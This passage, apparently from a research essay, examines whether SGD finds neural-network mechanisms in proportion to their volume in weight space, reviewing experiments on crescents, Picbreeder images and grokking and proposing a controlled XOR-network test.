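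They trained 500 networks from different random starts on 512 points that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They approximated the posterior with a sampler that adds noise to gradient descent, sorted the solutions from both procedures into clusters, and compared each cluster's share. One cluster had a larger share under SGD than under the sampler. They then raised SGD's shares to a power and rescaled them to add up to 1, which can make a distribution more even. For example, taking square roots turns shares of 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. After this correction, the two distributions almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

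The match is less impressive than it looks. The sampler started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ and took very small steps, so it could not have found a large region that SGD never reaches. The correction also depends on a length scale, which the researchers chose by comparing SGD's actual distribution with the one their theory predicted. The clusters are groups of solutions that have not been matched to particular algorithms. The experiment supports a claim about how SGD spreads out near the solutions it finds, but it does not show how often SGD finds each mechanism.

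Other measurements in the same paper suggest that a network may not train long enough to reach long-run proportions. In a small language model with 33 million weights, the distance the weights moved during further training grew roughly as t^0.49, where t is the training time. This is close to ordinary diffusion, which has an exponent of 0.5. In ResNet18, an image network, the exponent was 0.004, so doubling the training time would add only about 0.3% to the distance. A network that moves so slowly is unlikely to switch between distant mechanisms, so its mechanism probably depends on where earlier training left its weights.

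### Comparing one training method with another

Other experiments compare networks from different training procedures without sampling the posterior. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), the networks take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour. Running a network on every pixel produces an image that records all of its outputs on the grid. Each hidden unit's activations also form an image, which makes it easy to see how the network builds the final picture.

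Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a project in which people guided the evolution of images by choosing the ones they liked. One produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a network to produce the same picture, and its internals were very different. The evolved network mostly represented separate parts of the picture separately, and it reused a representation wherever it was needed. The SGD-trained network split related information into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated information together. Varying a single weight was much more likely to change just one meaningful aspect of an image in the evolved networks than in the SGD-trained ones.

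This is good evidence that the way people or algorithms search for a network can affect its mechanism even when the output is the same. If the difference is systematic, at most one of the two procedures can select mechanisms in proportion to volume. The experiment can't show which one, if either, because it includes no random networks that produce the skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the disorganisation comes from aiming at a single fixed target rather than from SGD itself, and that other methods with such a target would often produce it too.

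*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference between two ways of training the same architecture. In steady learning, unlike in grokking, a network generalises at about the same time as it fits its training data. The researchers switched between the two by changing the scale of the starting weights. One task was addition modulo 113, and the other was classifying 16 × 16 grids of up and down arrows, a simple model of a magnet, as ordered or disordered.

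Both kinds of training led to the same features. On the magnet task, every unit in the last hidden layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows disagree. On modular addition, most hidden units responded to a single frequency. But the networks encoded these features with different efficiency. When Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, some steadily trained addition networks kept their accuracy far better than the grokked ones. In an extreme case, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. This advantage disappeared when they increased the batch size from 64 to 200, so it is not a general property of steady learning. In a later talk, *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe reported shared features across three tasks, including MNIST.

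On modular addition, the researchers found no relationship between a network's compressibility and its estimated local learning coefficient (λ). If the estimates are accurate, λ doesn't explain why training produced one encoding rather than the other. These networks probably still count as having the same mechanism, because they compute the same intermediate quantities.

The starting scale of the weights matters for the volume hypothesis. In a ReLU network without biases, sampling random networks and checking only their labels would find compressible encodings equally often at every scale, because rescaling all the weights changes neither the labels nor the weights' ranking by size. If training finds these encodings more often at some scales than at others, it cannot match random sampling at every scale. Manning-Coe and colleagues did not sample random networks to check this.

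### A decisive experiment

A direct test would hold the function fixed and count mechanisms under both SGD and random sampling. Experimenters could start with the XOR network with two hidden units, replacing the thresholds with steep S-shaped curves so that SGD can train it. The training set would contain all four inputs, so every network that fits it would compute XOR. For each procedure, the fraction of these networks that use mechanism A ("at least one input is on, but not both") would estimate P(A|f,S), and experimenters could compare the two estimates.

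The experimenters would need to agree on a classifier before seeing any results. For example, it could count a hidden unit as 1 when its output is above one half and as 0 otherwise, then assign the network to A, B or "neither". To check the assignment, they could replace the hidden outputs with these 0s and 1s and see whether the network still computes XOR. A fixed cutoff prevents the same unit from passing as several different gates, which units did in the study by Méloux and colleagues. Some networks would still be ambiguous. Furman points out that a smooth path can connect two networks that clearly run different programs, with no natural point at which the program changes. The experimenters should therefore report how many networks fall under "neither" and repeat the analysis with other cutoffs.

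With every weight and bias between −1 and 1, the odds of two to one are too small to test the volume heuristic. Narrowing the range of the biases fixes this. If they lie between −s and s, a threshold unit computes AND or NAND with probability s²/48 each, OR or NOR with probability (1 − s + s²/3)/8 each, and each gate of the type "a not b" with probability (1 − s²/3)/16. Since the output unit contributes equally to both mechanisms, the odds of B to A are

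3(1 − s²/3)² / [2s²(1 − s + s²/3)].

| Range of the biases | Odds of B to A under random sampling |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 8.6 to 1 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 165 to 1 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | about 15,000 to 1 |

Rejection sampling remains practical even in the last row, where ten billion draws would produce about 1,300 networks that use A. The odds would differ somewhat with S-shaped units, but the experimenters could measure them the same way.

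They would then train networks from the same starting distributions and stop each run as soon as it fits. If SGD selects mechanisms by volume, the odds among trained networks should rise along with those in the table. There is good reason to suspect they won't, because training can move a bias out of its starting range and so build an AND gate that random sampling almost never produces. When all biases start at exactly zero, as they did in the Oxford MNIST networks, mechanism A has no volume in the threshold version, but training may still reach it.

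A thousand networks from each procedure would be enough to distinguish a share of 67% from one of 60%, though comparing the shares in the lower rows of the table would take more. The main runs should use no weight decay. Repeating them with weight decay, longer training and different starting scales would show whether any match depends on these choices.

Researchers could then repeat the comparison on the network with seven binary inputs, which has already been sampled ten billion times. They would train on some of the 128 input patterns, group the networks by their outputs on all 128, and compare mechanisms within each group. Mechanisms would be harder to recognise there, so researchers should first validate the classifier on networks with known algorithms, like those that Sun and Toneva built by hand.

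For networks too large for rejection sampling, Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. That volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how often SGD finds a given mechanism, then compare that with the mechanism's share of the posterior.
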